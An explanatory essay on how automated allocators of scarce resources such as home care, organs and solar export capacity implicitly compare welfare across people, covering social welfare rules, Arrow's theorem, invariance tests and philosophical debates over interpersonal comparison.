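# How AI systems that allocate resources should compare welfare across people

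## Why dividing resources requires comparing people

An allocator is an automated system that decides who receives a scarce resource, or ranks the candidates for it. Hospitals, governments and charities use allocators to share out donated organs, hours of home care, housing and aid money. A kidney given to one patient can't go to another, so whoever builds the allocator has to decide, deliberately or not, how much one person's gain counts against another's. Economists and philosophers call this an interpersonal comparison of welfare, where welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person.

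### What allocators decide today

*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) reported that AI was already helping to distribute housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations. Other teams have built allocators for kidney exchange and refugee resettlement, and most of that work has aimed to make such programmes more efficient, according to *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022). Britain ranks patients for donated livers using a score that predicts survival. Aiken and colleagues applied machine learning to phone data to choose who should receive humanitarian aid (cited in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, 2023).

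Some scarce resources are less obvious than a donated liver. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that any learning system used on people allocates something limited, if only accuracy, since one model cannot be right about everybody. This is a broad use of "allocate", but it fits chatbots well. A developer chooses one style of answering for millions of users, and long, cautious answers protect some of them but waste the time of others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between its answers, usually represents all those users with a single score. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it also takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Specifying social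 alignment requires saying how to weigh the affected people against one another.

Support at Home, Australia's home-care programme for older people, allocates care largely by formula. An assessor enters a person's circumstances into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's level of funding and another sets their priority in the queue, and assessors have no legal power to replace either result, according to EconoTimes's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting just for an assessment, for 53.5 days on average, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

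### Ana, Ben and 100 hours of care

Suppose an allocator has 100 hours of home care to divide between two people. Ana's welfare from h hours is 10√h. Ben is disabled, and his welfare from h hours is 5√h because much of each visit goes on lifting, washing and dressing before it can go on anything else. This example is invented, and many disabled people gain more from an hour of care than others do. A person's conversion rate is the welfare they get from a given amount of a resource, so Ana's is twice Ben's. For both of them, each additional hour adds less welfare than the one before. Ana's first 25 hours raise her welfare from 0 to 50, and the next 25 raise it only to 70.7.

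One obvious rule, which economists call the utilitarian sum, is to maximize total welfare. When Ana has a hours, one more adds about 5/√a to her welfare; when Ben has b hours, one more adds about 2.5/√b to his. As long as these gains differ, moving time to the person who would gain more from it raises the total. The gains are equal when √a = 2√b, or a = 4b. With 100 hours to share, Ana gets 80 and Ben gets 20.

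An allocator that aims instead at equal welfare needs 10√a = 5√b, so b = 4a and the split reverses to 20 hours for Ana and 80 for Ben. Maximizing the Nash product gives a split between these two. The Nash product is the product of people's gains over a baseline, which here is the welfare of 0 that each has without care. It equals 10√a × 5√b = 50√(ab), which is largest when Ana and Ben each get 50 hours.

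| Rule | Hours (Ana, Ben) | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 80, 20 | 89.4 | 22.4 | 111.8 |
| Nash product | 50, 50 | 70.7 | 35.4 | 106.1 |
| Equal welfare | 20, 80 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 89.4 |

Going from the top row to the bottom row lowers Ana's welfare by 44.7 units and raises Ben's by 22.4, so Ana loses about two units for every unit Ben gains. Given the same figures, some people think Ana's loss is plainly too large and others think Ben is owed the gain.

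Institutions that ration things have their own principles, often older than economists' formulas. Das, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, describes three that depend on individual welfare. Transplant services often put the sickest first. Selective schools may take the pupils who will be best off afterwards, even if the school does little for them. Battlefield medics treat the wounded whose condition treatment will improve most. If the allocator hands out Ana and Ben's hours one at a time, "neediest first" leads to the 20/80 split, "greatest improvement" leads to 80/20, and "best off afterwards" gives Ana all 100 hours.

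### What the numbers mean

The formulas 10√h and 5√h are utility functions, which use numbers to represent a person's preferences or welfare. A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers means anything. As an ordinal function, 10√h shows only that Ana prefers more hours to fewer, and h or h² would represent the same preference. A utility function is cardinal if the sizes of the differences mean something too, in which case 10√h also shows that Ana's first 25 hours did more for her than her next 25. Some preferences fit no utility function, as Korinek and Balwit point out. Lexicographic preferences are the standard example. Someone who cares about safety above everything, and about comfort only to break ties, will accept no amount of comfort in exchange for a little less safety.

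Nothing so far relates Ana's numbers to Ben's. A level comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another, and a unit comparison is a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another loses. The two can support different allocations. At 50 hours each, Ben is worse off than Ana (35.4 against 70.7), which seems to be a reason to move hours to him. But the next hour would add about 0.7 to Ana's welfare and only 0.35 to his. The first and last rows of the table differ largely over which of these facts should decide the allocation.

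Philosophers give three main accounts of the welfare these numbers measure. Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure and the absence of suffering. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. An allocator's designer has usually chosen one of these theories by the time the questionnaire is written, and the choice can change Ben's formula. If he has grown used to seeing nobody and no longer minds, a weekly outing may add little pleasure and satisfy no strong wish, but an objective-list theorist would still count the company as a large gain.

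A social welfare function, such as the utilitarian sum or the Nash product, is a rule that turns everyone's welfare numbers into a single ranking of outcomes. Nearly everyone who designs such rules accepts the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers the first. So a plan that gives Ana and Ben 40 hours each and leaves 20 unused ranks below one that gives them 50 each. The principle is attractive because it requires no comparison between people, but it can't rank even the three splits in the table. They all use the full 100 hours, so moving from one to another always takes hours from somebody.

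### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps rankings alone could do more than that. People reveal rankings whenever they choose, and an allocator that used nothing else would not need to know how Ana's welfare measures up against Ben's. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked under this restriction in 1951, because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. He asked which rules can turn individual rankings into a social one while meeting a few conditions. Later writers have settled on five, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out formally. In plain words:

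- The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, that option ranks higher.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the social ones.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of some third option.

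Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting is the natural candidate, and the Marquis de Condorcet had found its weakness by 1785. It appears as soon as a third client joins the home-care case. Let Cara be as self-interested as the other two, and compare three plans:

| Plan | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Cara's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0 |
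| Y | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Z | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Ana and Cara prefer plan Y to plan X, Ben and Cara prefer Z to Y, and Ana and Ben prefer X to Z. Whichever plan is in force, two of the three clients will vote to replace it, so the voting can continue indefinitely.

Voting fails for Ana, Ben and Cara even though each cares only about their own share. This answers the objection that the first condition asks too much by requiring a rule to handle even people who would rather have less. Arrow himself granted that a rule need not do this if people care only about their own share.

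A more basic problem with rankings is that they don't show who is worse off. Ana ranks 80 hours above 50 and 50 above 20, and so does Ben. Their rankings would be the same if Ana were disabled instead of Ben, so an allocator that uses only rankings must divide the hours the same way in either case. In a starker example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and somebody proposes moving money from Peter to Paul. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Peter would still oppose the transfer and Paul would still favor it. Anyone who judges by their preferences alone must therefore treat giving to the poor and taking from the poor alike.

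Measuring each person's welfare separately, however well, does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds when the rule uses cardinal utilities, as long as nothing connects one person's scale to another's. Once the scales are comparable, many rules become possible, including the utilitarian sum.

Arrow's theorem doesn't force everyone to compare welfare. Some theorists drop the fifth condition and use more of the information in people's rankings, as one family of fairness rules does. Others ask people to grade the options (good, acceptable, terrible) and compare the options by their median grade, which satisfies graded versions of all five conditions. But grading works only if people share a standard for words like "terrible", and such a standard is already close to a level comparison. If Ana calls "terrible" what Ben calls "acceptable",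 the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

### Leaving the comparison out

An allocator still has to divide hours among people, and each of the things it would usually count implies a comparison of their welfare. A cautious designer might consider such comparisons too contentious for software, but limiting the allocator to the usual things anyone can count would not avoid them.

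An equal split gives Ana and Ben 50 hours each. Suppose the allocator maximises Ana's welfare plus w times Ben's, where w is the weight on a unit of his welfare. The best split then satisfies w = 2√(b/a), so the 80/20 split corresponds to a weight of 1, equal hours to a weight of 2, and the 20/80 split to a weight of 4. An allocator would therefore choose equal hours if it counted each unit of Ben's welfare double. A defender of equal hours can fairly reply that she never weighed their welfare, and that she gave Ana and Ben the same because they have the same claim on the service. That is a serious position about what people are owed, but it doesn't change what Ana and Ben end up with, or the rate at which the allocator has in effect traded one person's welfare against the other's.

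Money is a worse measure of welfare. Suppose an extra hour would add 0.5 units to either Ana's or Ben's welfare, but Ana is richer, so a dollar is worth 0.01 units to her and 0.05 to Ben. Ana will pay up to $50 for the hour and Ben up to $10. An allocator that follows willingness to pay would therefore value Ana's gain five times as much as Ben's, even though the gains are equal.

Das notes that allocators for homelessness services and liver transplants use scores of vulnerability or disease severity in place of welfare, treating a high score as a sign of low welfare. Ranking people by such a score, or by predicted risk, compares their levels of welfare but ignores how much the resource would help each of them. Suppose care would cut Ana's chance of a hospital stay from 30% to 10%, and Ben's from 60% to 55%. Ranking by risk puts Ben first, but ranking by reduction in risk puts Ana first.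 Both rankings also assume, without checking, that a hospital stay would be equally bad for Ana and Ben.

Even accuracy, the default goal in machine learning, implicitly compares people. Rosenfeld and Xu write social welfare as a weighted average of individual utilities, with weights that the planner chooses. They show that accuracy is the special case where the weights are equal and a person's utility is 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 applicants for care, 100 of whom have a rare condition. A revision that corrects 12 errors among the 900 without the condition and introduces 10 among the 100 with it raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The engineer who adopts it has decided that the 12 corrections outweigh the 10 new errors, without asking how much a wrong answer would harm any of the applicants.

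Support at Home's funding rules depend on a comparison of this sort. When demand is high, people may receive 60% of their budget at first and the rest later, but those in the "urgent" category always get the full amount, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025). The money for three full budgets can start five people at 60%. If welfare rises with the square root of the budget, as it does for Ana and Ben, each of the five gets about 77% of the benefit of full funding, for a total of about 3.9 full benefits instead of 3. This is a respectable argument for spreading the money thinly, and it depends on a unit comparison because it requires that the two extra people gain more than the other three lose. The exemption for urgent cases also depends on a unit comparison. The last 40% of an urgent person's budget would cover two-thirds of an interim budget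 for someone else at the same funding level, but the rule gives that money to the urgent person.

Both choices may well be right, but older Australians have had little chance to examine the comparisons built into the algorithms. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, called the assessment tool a "technological black box" and recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate, EconoTimes reported. A parliamentary committee recommended a clinical override the following month, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). An override would correct some bad results, but it would also leave the comparison to a clinician who sees only one patient and not the people who will wait longer as a result.

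## Which comparisons each allocation rule needs

Spreading care budgets thinly requires a unit comparison, and ranking clients by risk requires a level comparison. Between 1970 and 1980, Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts developed a general method for finding such assumptions, so designers don't have to look for them one rule at a time. In d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976), *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, a planner knows everyone's utility function and must derive one ranking of the feasible outcomes. Which rankings make sense depends on which features of those functions are meaningful. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that giving the planner richer information about welfare is the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem. The method shows only what follows if comparisons between people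 are meaningful, which is disputed.

### Rescaling Ben's numbers

The planner lists every change to people's welfare numbers that would leave the facts about their welfare the same, and rejects any rule that ranks outcomes differently after one of those changes. For example, switching from kilograms to grams changes the numbers on a set of parcels but not their weights, so a rule for loading a van should give the same answer in either unit.

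Suppose Ben's utility function is cardinal, but nothing connects his scale to Ana's. Then 10√h describes Ben as well as 5√h does, and doubling his numbers should make no difference to the split. The table shows how this change and two others affect three rules. Maximin, the only new rule, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, which for Ana and Ben means equal welfare.

| Change to the numbers | Utilitarian sum | Maximin | Nash product |
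|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 20 | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |
| Double Ben's | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Add 30 to Ben's | 80, 20 | 45, 55 | 50, 50 |
| Stretch everyone's: u becomes u + u²/100 | 96, 4 | 20, 80 | 53, 47 |

Of the changes, only adding 30 to Ben's numbers leaves the utilitarian split the same, because a constant raises the total by the same amount whatever Ben receives. The utilitarian sum therefore needs a common unit for Ana and Ben but no common zero. Only the stretch leaves the maximin split the same, because it changes the gaps between welfare levels but not their order. Maximin therefore requires information about who is worse off, but not by how much. The Nash split stays the same under both changes that affect only Ben's numbers. It changes under the stretch because the Nash product depends on the relative sizes of each person's own gains, which the stretch alters.

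Engineers often measure waste by dividing the best total welfare a system could reach by the total it reaches when everyone acts selfishly. This ratio also depends on the units. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-player game in which the ratio is 3/2. Tripling one player's welfare numbers leaves the players' behavior unchanged but raises the ratio to 13/8. If the engineers use the Nash product instead of the total, the ratio is 9/4 in both cases.

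### What each assumption permits

The test becomes powerful when combined with a few of Arrow's conditions. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects the main results into one theorem for engineers. It keeps Arrow's requirements that a rule work in every case, respect the Pareto principle and ignore third options when ranking two outcomes (independence). Together with continuity, which stops tiny changes in welfare from reversing a strict ranking, these conditions imply that the ranking depends only on people's welfare numbers. A promise to Ben that he would get 60 hours therefore affects the ranking only if breaking it lowers somebody's welfare.

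The table below includes two further conditions. Anonymity means that swapping two people's utility functions makes no difference. Separability means that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it.

| What the numbers show | Changes that must not matter | Rules that remain | Extra conditions | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | A separate stretch for each person | Dictatorship | None | Arrow |
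| Sizes of each person's own gains | A separate unit and zero for each person | Dictatorship | None | Sen |
| The same | The same | Nash product, perhaps weighted | Ranking may also depend on one benchmark outcome | Roberts |
| Unit comparisons | A new common unit, separate zeros | Weighted utilitarian sum | Anonymity makes the weights equal | d'Aspremont and Gevers; Roberts |
| Level comparisons | One stretch for everybody | Maximin | Anonymity and an equity condition | d'Aspremont and Gevers; Roberts |
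| Levels and units | A new common unit and zero | Average welfare, adjusted for its spread | Anonymity makes the adjustment treat people alike | Roberts |
| Levels, units and a common zero | A new common unit | Power means | Positive welfare, anonymity, separability | Roberts |

The economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum in the fourth row differently, from assumptions about choice under risk.

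A rule can use information about who is worse off without favoring the worst off. A rule that maximized the welfare of the best-off person, or of the median person, would use the same information and pass the same test. The equity condition excludes those rules by requiring that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, provided it leaves their order unchanged and affects nobody else. D'Aspremont and Gevers found that, without this condition, a rule that uses only level comparisons and satisfies anonymity, separability and a slightly stronger Pareto principle must be either leximin or its mirror image. Leximin puts the worst-off person first and breaks ties by the next worst off, while its mirror image starts with the best off.

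A designer who accepts equity between two people can't easily limit it to cases with few people. Hammond (1979) proves in *Equity in Two Person Situations* that if a rule uses level comparisons, satisfies independence, and chooses equitably whenever only two people have anything at stake, it must choose equitably in the same sense for any number of people. With 10,000 clients, the principle that favors Ben over Ana can require large losses for 9,999 of them in exchange for a small gain to the one who is worst off.

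When both levels and units of welfare can be compared across people, a rule can compromise between the utilitarian sum and maximin. One such rule maximizes (1 − γ) times average welfare plus γ times the lowest welfare, where γ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the utilitarian sum, and γ = 1 gives maximin. For Ana and Ben, γ = 1/3 gives 50 hours each, and any γ of 0.6 or more gives the 20/80 split. The theorem doesn't determine γ, so the designer has to choose it.

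Even this much information permits only rules that are insensitive to a range of distributional questions, as Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, a critique of the method he helped to build. For example, adding 1,000 to everybody's welfare must not change the ranking, because the common zero is arbitrary. So a rule can't give more weight to inequality among people in misery than to the same inequality among people in comfort, though many people would want it to.

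Fixing a common zero removes that restriction. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe the extra information as a zero comparison, which shows whether a person's welfare is positive, negative or zero. Numbers with a common unit and zero form a shared ratio scale, on which "twice as well off" makes sense across people. The rules in the last row of the table raise each person's welfare to a power q, average the results and take the q-th root. Setting q = 1 gives the 80/20 split, and q = 1/2 gives 61/39. The limit at q = 0 is the Nash product, which gives 50/50. Setting q = −1 gives 39/61, and as q falls further the split approaches maximin's 20/80.

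Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use this family to define what it would mean for a policymaking AI to be aligned with a society. They assume that everyone's utility is positive. This assumption matters because, as Nebel (2023) explains in *Ethics without numbers*, no continuous rule that gives priority to the worse off passes the ratio-scale test if some people's welfare can fall below zero. That is a problem for a system that allocates palliative care, for example, where welfare below zero is a real possibility.

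### The Nash product and its baseline

The Nash product can rank splits even when nothing connects Ana's scale to Ben's, although Sen's theorem seems to exclude every acceptable rule in that case. Multiplying Ben's gains by a positive number multiplies the product for every split by that number, so the order of the splits stays the same. Adding a constant to his numbers doesn't change the order either, because his baseline rises by the same amount and the constant cancels when the allocator subtracts the baseline.

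In return, the Nash product lacks full independence, because its ranking of two splits also depends on people's welfare in a third outcome, the baseline. It meets a weaker condition that Shilov and colleagues call partial independence, which allows a single fixed baseline that is at least as bad for everyone as any other outcome under consideration. If each person's scale already has a meaningful zero and all the numbers are positive, that zero can serve as the baseline instead.

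The Nash product still compares percentage changes in people's gains. At 50 hours each, moving one hour to Ana would raise her gain by about 1% and lower Ben's by about 1%, and the rule counts those changes as equal. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) examines the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare. It concedes that the claim is false if read narrowly, but defends a broader version. The Nash product fits the broader version because, like an equal split of hours, it trades one person's gain against another's.

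An allocator usually works with a proxy for welfare, such as hours of care. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows when a proxy is good enough for the Nash rule, which ranks splits by the product of people's gains. Each person's measured gain must equal their true gain raised to some power and multiplied by a constant. The power must be the same for everyone, but the constant can differ. Hours of care meet this condition for Ana and Ben because each person's hours are proportional to the square of their welfare. An allocator could therefore multiply Ana's hours by Ben's and rank every split correctly without knowing either formula. But if Ben's welfare grew with the fourth root of his hours, the powers would differ. The correct Nash split would then give Ana 67% of the hours and Ben 33%, but the allocator would still choose 50/50.

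The choice of baseline can matter as much as any weight. So far the baseline has been no care at all. Suppose instead that it is an existing scheme that guarantees Ana 25 hours and Ben none. Ana's gain from *a* hours becomes 10√a − 50, and the split that maximizes the product of their gains gives Ana about 71 hours and Ben about 29. If the guarantee belongs to Ben, the split is reversed. In both cases the person with the guarantee gets more than twice as much care as the other.

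That may be right if the guarantee reflects a legitimate entitlement. It looks worse if Ana got her 25 hours because she applied first or knew whom to call. Measuring from no care at all avoids this problem, but subtracting that baseline removes differences in how people would fare without care. Ana might manage tolerably while Ben is in danger, and the calculation would leave that out.

### When the change is real

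Suppose Ben gets a hoist that halves the time his carers spend lifting him, and each amount of care now gives him twice as much welfare. His formula changes from 5√h to 10√h. It changed in the same way when the allocator adopted a smaller unit for him, but this time his life has changed too. A utilitarian should change the split from 80/20 to 50/50, and a supporter of maximin should move hours from Ben to Ana.

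Sen noticed in 1977 that his framework can't distinguish everyone having more welfare from welfare being measured in a smaller unit. Nebel develops this point into an objection to the whole test. He replaces the numbers with the levels of welfare they stand for, and shows that a rule can fail the test while using only the comparisons the planner is allowed to make.

One of his examples first maximizes the number of people above a certain level of welfare and then applies leximin. If that level is just below 50 on the original scale, Ana needs about 25 hours to get above it and Ben needs nearly all 100, so only one of them can. The rule gives Ana about 25 hours and Ben the rest. If we double everyone's numbers but keep the cutoff near 50, both people can get above it and the split returns to 20/80, so the rule fails the test. But the cutoff is meant to be a level of welfare, such as being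 able to wash and eat every day, so anyone who changes the unit should convert the cutoff too. Finding out who is above that level doesn't require knowing how much better off one person is than another.

Nebel's objection refutes the claim that a rule which fails the test must be meaningless, but he grants that, other things being equal, a theory that passes is preferable. The test is also useful in practice, because an allocator receives numbers and can't tell a hoist from a change of unit unless somebody records the hoist. A designer who can't say where a cutoff or weight came from has good reason to distrust it if the result changes with the unit.

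Limits on comparison can also be a moral choice. Shilov and colleagues mention a traffic controller that could give priority to vehicles already delayed. The delays are easy to measure and compare, but a city might still decide they should not affect who goes next.

### Sharing out cuts to solar power

Household solar panels sometimes produce more electricity than the local network can carry, and the operator must then decide whose output to cut. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) assume that the operator can compare gains within a household but not between households. They reject full comparison because treating a unit of energy as worth the same to everyone, as wholesale markets do, is hard to justify for households without studying what the energy does for each of them.

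The Nash product fits that assumption, but Matt and colleagues choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. This rule considers each household's fallback level of welfare and the highest level it could reach. The operator moves every household the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its maximum, and makes that fraction as large as the network allows. For Ana and Ben, whose best possible outcomes are 100 and 50 units of welfare, the rule gives each of them 50 hours and about 71% of their maximum welfare.

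Matt and colleagues prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule because they worry that people would be discouraged from upgrading their equipment if improvements to the network could leave them worse off. Suppose two households could each export 10 kilowatts if they had the network to themselves, but only 7.5 each when both export at once. An upgrade then allows either 10 from the first and 7 from the second, or about 7.7 from each. Maximizing the Nash product gives them 10 and 7, since 10 × 7 exceeds 7.7 × 7.7, so the second household exports less than it did before the upgrade. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both households about 7.7.

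They also show that four existing schemes for sharing the cuts are the same rule with different reference points. In a simplified case that illustrates the differences, household P can generate 10 kilowatts and uses 1, household Q can generate 5 and uses 2, and the network can take 6 in total.

| Fallback | Best case | What is equal | Exports (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full generation | Share of generation allowed | 5, 1 |
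| Own use | Full generation | Share of possible exports allowed | 4.5, 1.5 |
| Own use | Own use plus a common allowance | Exports | 3, 3 |
| Full generation minus a common cut | Full generation | Kilowatts cut | 6, 0 |

None of the four schemes compares the households' welfare, yet Q's exports range from 0 to 3 kilowatts across them. An operator who refuses to compare welfare still has to decide what each household is entitled to. Matt and colleagues regard this as progress, because people can read and dispute a stated entitlement more easily than a fairness index. They simulated the schemes for five households on a network modeled on a neighborhood in Walenstadt, Switzerland. At the midday peak, maximizing total generation and maximizing the Nash product of exports both cut some households far more than others, depending on their electrical distance from the substation.

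### Choosing a rule for other automated systems

*Welfarist Control Design* extends the approach to automated systems in general, and Hall and colleagues leave the level of comparison to each application. For solar power, they suppose that each kilowatt cut causes a household some loss. If the operator knows these losses and they are equal, unit comparison is defensible and the operator should minimize the total cut. If the losses differ and the operator can't verify them, Hall and colleagues recommend the Nash product, with a complete cut as the baseline. An operator who can tell only which household is worst affected should use maximin.

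Shilov and Bolognani, two of the three researchers on the Walenstadt study, also worked on this paper. The two papers agree about which comparisons are possible, but they recommend different rules for households with unknown costs because of the extra requirement that nobody should lose from an improvement to the network.

Hall and colleagues also simulate a transmitter that sends video to three users with connections of varying quality. Under the utilitarian sum, the transmitter gives its power to the users who can turn it into the most frames per second and leaves little or none for the others. Under the Nash product, it gives all three equal power as long as nobody has reached full quality. Under maximin, it tries to equalize their frame rates.

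For public transport, Hall and colleagues judge full comparison acceptable because they measure every benefit in minutes of waiting saved. In their example, six buses serve a city, three serve a suburb and four are spare. Each route takes an hour, so the average wait is 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the suburb. One spare bus would save each city traveler about 0.7 minutes or each suburban traveler 2.5. Under a utilitarian rule, the first spare therefore goes to the city only if the city has more than 3.5 times as many travelers. Hall and colleagues prefer maximin, which narrows the gap between the two areas, because the operator is obliged to provide an equitable service.

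However, their maximin rule compares areas by the total number of minutes that travelers in each area save. If the city has four times as many travelers as the suburbs, equal totals mean that suburban travelers each save four times as many minutes on average. A minute may also matter more to a nurse who is late for a shift than to a tourist. Hall and colleagues ask designers to publish the level of comparison they assumed, along with the rule and its weights. For the buses, designers should also state that the rule adds up minutes by area and counts every minute the same.

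## Whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's

A rule that relies on comparing levels or units of welfare is sound only if those comparisons are. In the mid-twentieth century, most economists thought that nobody could make them scientifically, and some thought the idea was meaningless. Philosophers have since raised a separate doubt about comparing satisfied preferences.

### Robbins and Arrow

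Robbins (1932) attacked a familiar argument for redistribution in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound must be worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and moving it from rich to poor must raise total welfare. Robbins accepted that each person values an extra pound less as his own income rises, but denied that this showed anything about how a rich man's satisfaction compares with a poor man's.

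His reason was that no observation could settle the matter. Suppose two people disagree about whether Ana would rather have morning visits or evening ones. They can ask her, or offer her both and see what she does. If they disagree about whether Ana gets more satisfaction than Ben from 50 hours of care, asking won't help, because Ana may say that she does and Ben may say that he does. A blood test would only be a test of blood. The argument has four premises:

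1. Welfare is a feeling, such as satisfaction, which only the person who has it can experience.
2. Everyone else must rely on outward evidence, such as choices, words and bodily signs.
3. That evidence would be the same if all of one person's feelings were much stronger than another's.
4. A claim that no evidence could settle has no place in science.

The third premise is older than Robbins. The Victorian economist Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anybody finding out, as long as all its feelings were stronger by the same ratio. For example, if Ana's welfare were 10,000√h instead of 10√h, she would make the same choices.

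Robbins concluded that interpersonal comparisons are value judgements. If a man claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, Robbins thought we could call the claim hateful but not refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as a convention that makes for a stable society. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender. Arrow's theorem starts from the stronger view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* describes how doubts about these comparisons led economists to fall back on the Pareto principle, which several of them admitted could not guide policy.

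The philosopher Christian List (2002) shows in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that better evidence would not be enough to answer Robbins. Imagine a brain scanner whose reading always rises with a person's welfare. At 50 hours each, it reads 71 for Ana and 35 for Ben. Ana may be better off, or they may be equally well off, with Ben's brain producing about half the signal for the same welfare. Choosing between these explanations requires assuming that a given reading means the same welfare in everybody, which no reading can confirm.

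Even if the evidence doesn't settle how two people's welfare compares, a comparison may still be possible. List likens the problem to one in translation described by the philosopher W. V. Quine. When a foreign speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no evidence could rule out the odder reading. Translators choose the simpler one anyway. An allocator's designer could likewise assume that similar signs mean similar welfare unless there is evidence to the contrary. Or the designer could stipulate that a given condition, such as severe deprivation or having everything one needs, counts as the same level of welfare for everyone in it.

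This seems a good reply to the fourth premise. Suspecting that Ben's feelings are much weaker than they look is no better grounded than suspecting that he has none, and few people run public services on the suspicion that others have no feelings. Robbins was still right that the comparison involves an assumption, and that a designer should not present that assumption as a measurement.

### Hausman's argument about preferences

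Robbins's argument is about feelings. It does not directly affect the preference theory of welfare, because other people can find out what Ana wants. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that comparisons fail on this theory too. If welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, a welfare number marks a position in a person's ranking of possible lives. To compare Ana with Ben, we have to compare her position in her ranking with his in his.

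Comparing two people's welfare is easy at the extremes, since people at the top of their rankings have everything they want and people at the bottom have nothing they want. In between, a ranking doesn't show how high a position is, and counting the options above and below it doesn't help. Suppose Ben ranks living by the sea above his present life and living in hospital below it. He has one option on each side. If we count ten seaside towns separately, he has ten options above him and one below, though neither his life nor his wishes have changed.

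Preferences over gambles can supply cardinal numbers. Hausman thought that if those numbers have upper and lower limits, the only correct way to compare them across people is to set the bottom of everyone's scale to 0 and the top to 1. He also thought the results were morally unacceptable. Suppose Ben values the worst life he can conceive at 0, the best at 100 and his own at 60, which gives him a score of 0.6. Then he reads about a way of living that he would value at 150. His score falls to 0.4, so by this measure reading about it has reduced his welfare by a third.

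Hausman blames the preference theory because he thinks any tenable theory of welfare must allow acceptable comparisons. In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub disputes his claim that the 0-to-1 scale is the only option. She adds that his demand for acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible theories of welfare. Someone who switches from the preference theory to hedonism, for example, must still answer Robbins's objection.

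Objective-list theorists can compare welfare more easily, because other people can observe much of what is on their lists. Robbins's argument affects only the items that are feelings, and Hausman's affects none. But somebody has to decide how to weight the items, such as how much friendship makes up for a bad hip. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) points out that combining the items into one index, and using it for people with very different goals, raises questions close to the ones the list was meant to avoid. If Ana does better than Ben on every item, though, she is better off whatever the weights.

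### Imagining being Ana and being Ben

Harsanyi, a defender of utilitarianism, thought preferences could support comparisons between people if they covered more than one's own life. He asked an observer to rank being Ana in Ana's situation against being Ben in Ben's. Philosophers call such rankings extended preferences.

Suppose the observer, Dora, imagines having Ana's body, history, circumstances and tastes, along with 25 hours of care. Then she imagines having Ben's, with 100 hours. If Ben loves company and Dora hates it, she must imagine loving it. If she doesn't mind which of the two she would be, they are equally well off, which is a level comparison.

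Harsanyi added gambles to allow unit comparisons. Suppose Dora is indifferent between being Ben with 100 hours for certain and a coin toss that makes her Ana with either 100 hours or none. On Harsanyi's view, Ben's welfare with 100 hours is then halfway between Ana's welfare with no hours and her welfare with 100. Enough choices like these would produce the formulas 10√h for Ana and 5√h for Ben.

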